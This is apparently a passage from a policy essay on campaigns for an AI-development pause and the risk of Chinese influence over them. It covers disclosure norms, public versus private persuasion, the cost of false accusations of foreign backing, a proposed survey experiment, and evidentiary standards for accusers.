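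Contact with Chinese experts is worth keeping, because a pause that excludes China would do little good and they are among the few who can argue for one there. Openness makes it harder for Chinese officials to steer a campaign secretly. Organisers should publish who issued the invitation, who paid for travel and what official posts the guests hold, as Sanders told the audience about his two Chinese speakers. They can also publish a transcript. Guests may speak less freely in public, so some technical meetings will have to be private, but organisers can still disclose that they took place.

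None of these safeguards can stop strangers from spreading a campaign's message. Fake accounts could repeat a reciprocal demand but leave out the part about China. The campaign can publish its full demand prominently and disown such accounts when it learns of them.

### Public pressure and private talks

Some advocates of an agreement with China would rather persuade officials than the public. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, describes a "precision persuasion campaign" aimed at about a dozen people who might get Trump to propose a treaty. The coalition takes its name from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

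Private talks give foreign propagandists much less to amplify than public campaigns do, and they let negotiators hide how badly their side wants a deal. But a foreign intelligence service could exploit them too by cultivating a dozen advisers, and outsiders would be less likely to notice this than an attempt to influence a march.

The main objection is that officials may do nothing unless the public pushes them. In late September the White House said its new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Reagan's officials moved faster on arms talks when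 they wanted to reduce the freeze movement's momentum.

The walkout happened almost a month after the September agreements, so it could not have caused them. The agreements came after the employees' letter and Amodei's first essay, but the timing does not prove that either had any effect.

Campaigners can use both methods. On Putnam's theory, negotiators are in a stronger position when their public wants a deal but will reject one without inspections. Campaigners can help create such a public by including verification in their demands.

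### The cost of an accusation

An accusation of foreign backing can do harm even when it is false. SANE lost some supporters after it barred communists in 1960, and the people Kevin O'Leary accused in Utah had to defend themselves in public even though he had no evidence.

Loose accusations also make real interference harder to detect. If any contact with a Chinese official is treated as proof of guilt, a campaigner who receives a suspicious offer has good reason not to report it. A public that has heard several unfounded charges may ignore a well-founded one. Beijing might even benefit, since its operators could take credit for protests they had nothing to do with, as the KGB officer in the Netherlands did.

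The persuasion experiments of 2026 measured how a hidden message affects people's opinions. Measuring the effect of an accusation would require a different design. A researcher could show everyone the same petition for an AI pause and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would see only the petition, one would also read a politician's claim that China was behind it, one would read the claim with evidence of a payment, and one would read the claim followed by the campaign's denial. The researcher would then ask each person separately about the pause, the campaign and the danger of AI, because an accusation might damage trust in the campaign without changing anyone's mind about AI.

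Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. Comparing the second and third groups would be especially useful because it would show whether people respond to the evidence or just to the word "China".

### What an accuser should have to show

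More serious accusations need stronger evidence, as they did with the Soviet Union. Someone who says that Chinese accounts are posting about AI needs to show the accounts and explain what links them to China. An accusation that a group took Chinese state money should include the payer, the amount and the date, and trace the money through any intermediary to its source.

Anyone who says that China steered a campaign should identify a demand or plan that the campaign changed at China's request, and anyone who says that China decided a vote should explain why the result would have been different without China's involvement.

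Intelligence agencies cannot always publish their evidence, but they can say which of these charges they believe and how confident they are, roughly as the FBI did in 1983. Private accusers have less excuse for being vague. They should disclose their own funders and commercial interests, ask the accused for a reply before publishing, and correct mistakes as prominently as they made them. Politicians who cite them should check whether several reports rest on the same source.

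Campaigners should meet the same standard when they accuse their opponents. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) warns against letting self-interested industry leaders write the rules, which is a reasonable concern about motives. A campaigner who claims that an AI company is paying a particular critic of a pause to speak for it would need evidence of the payment.
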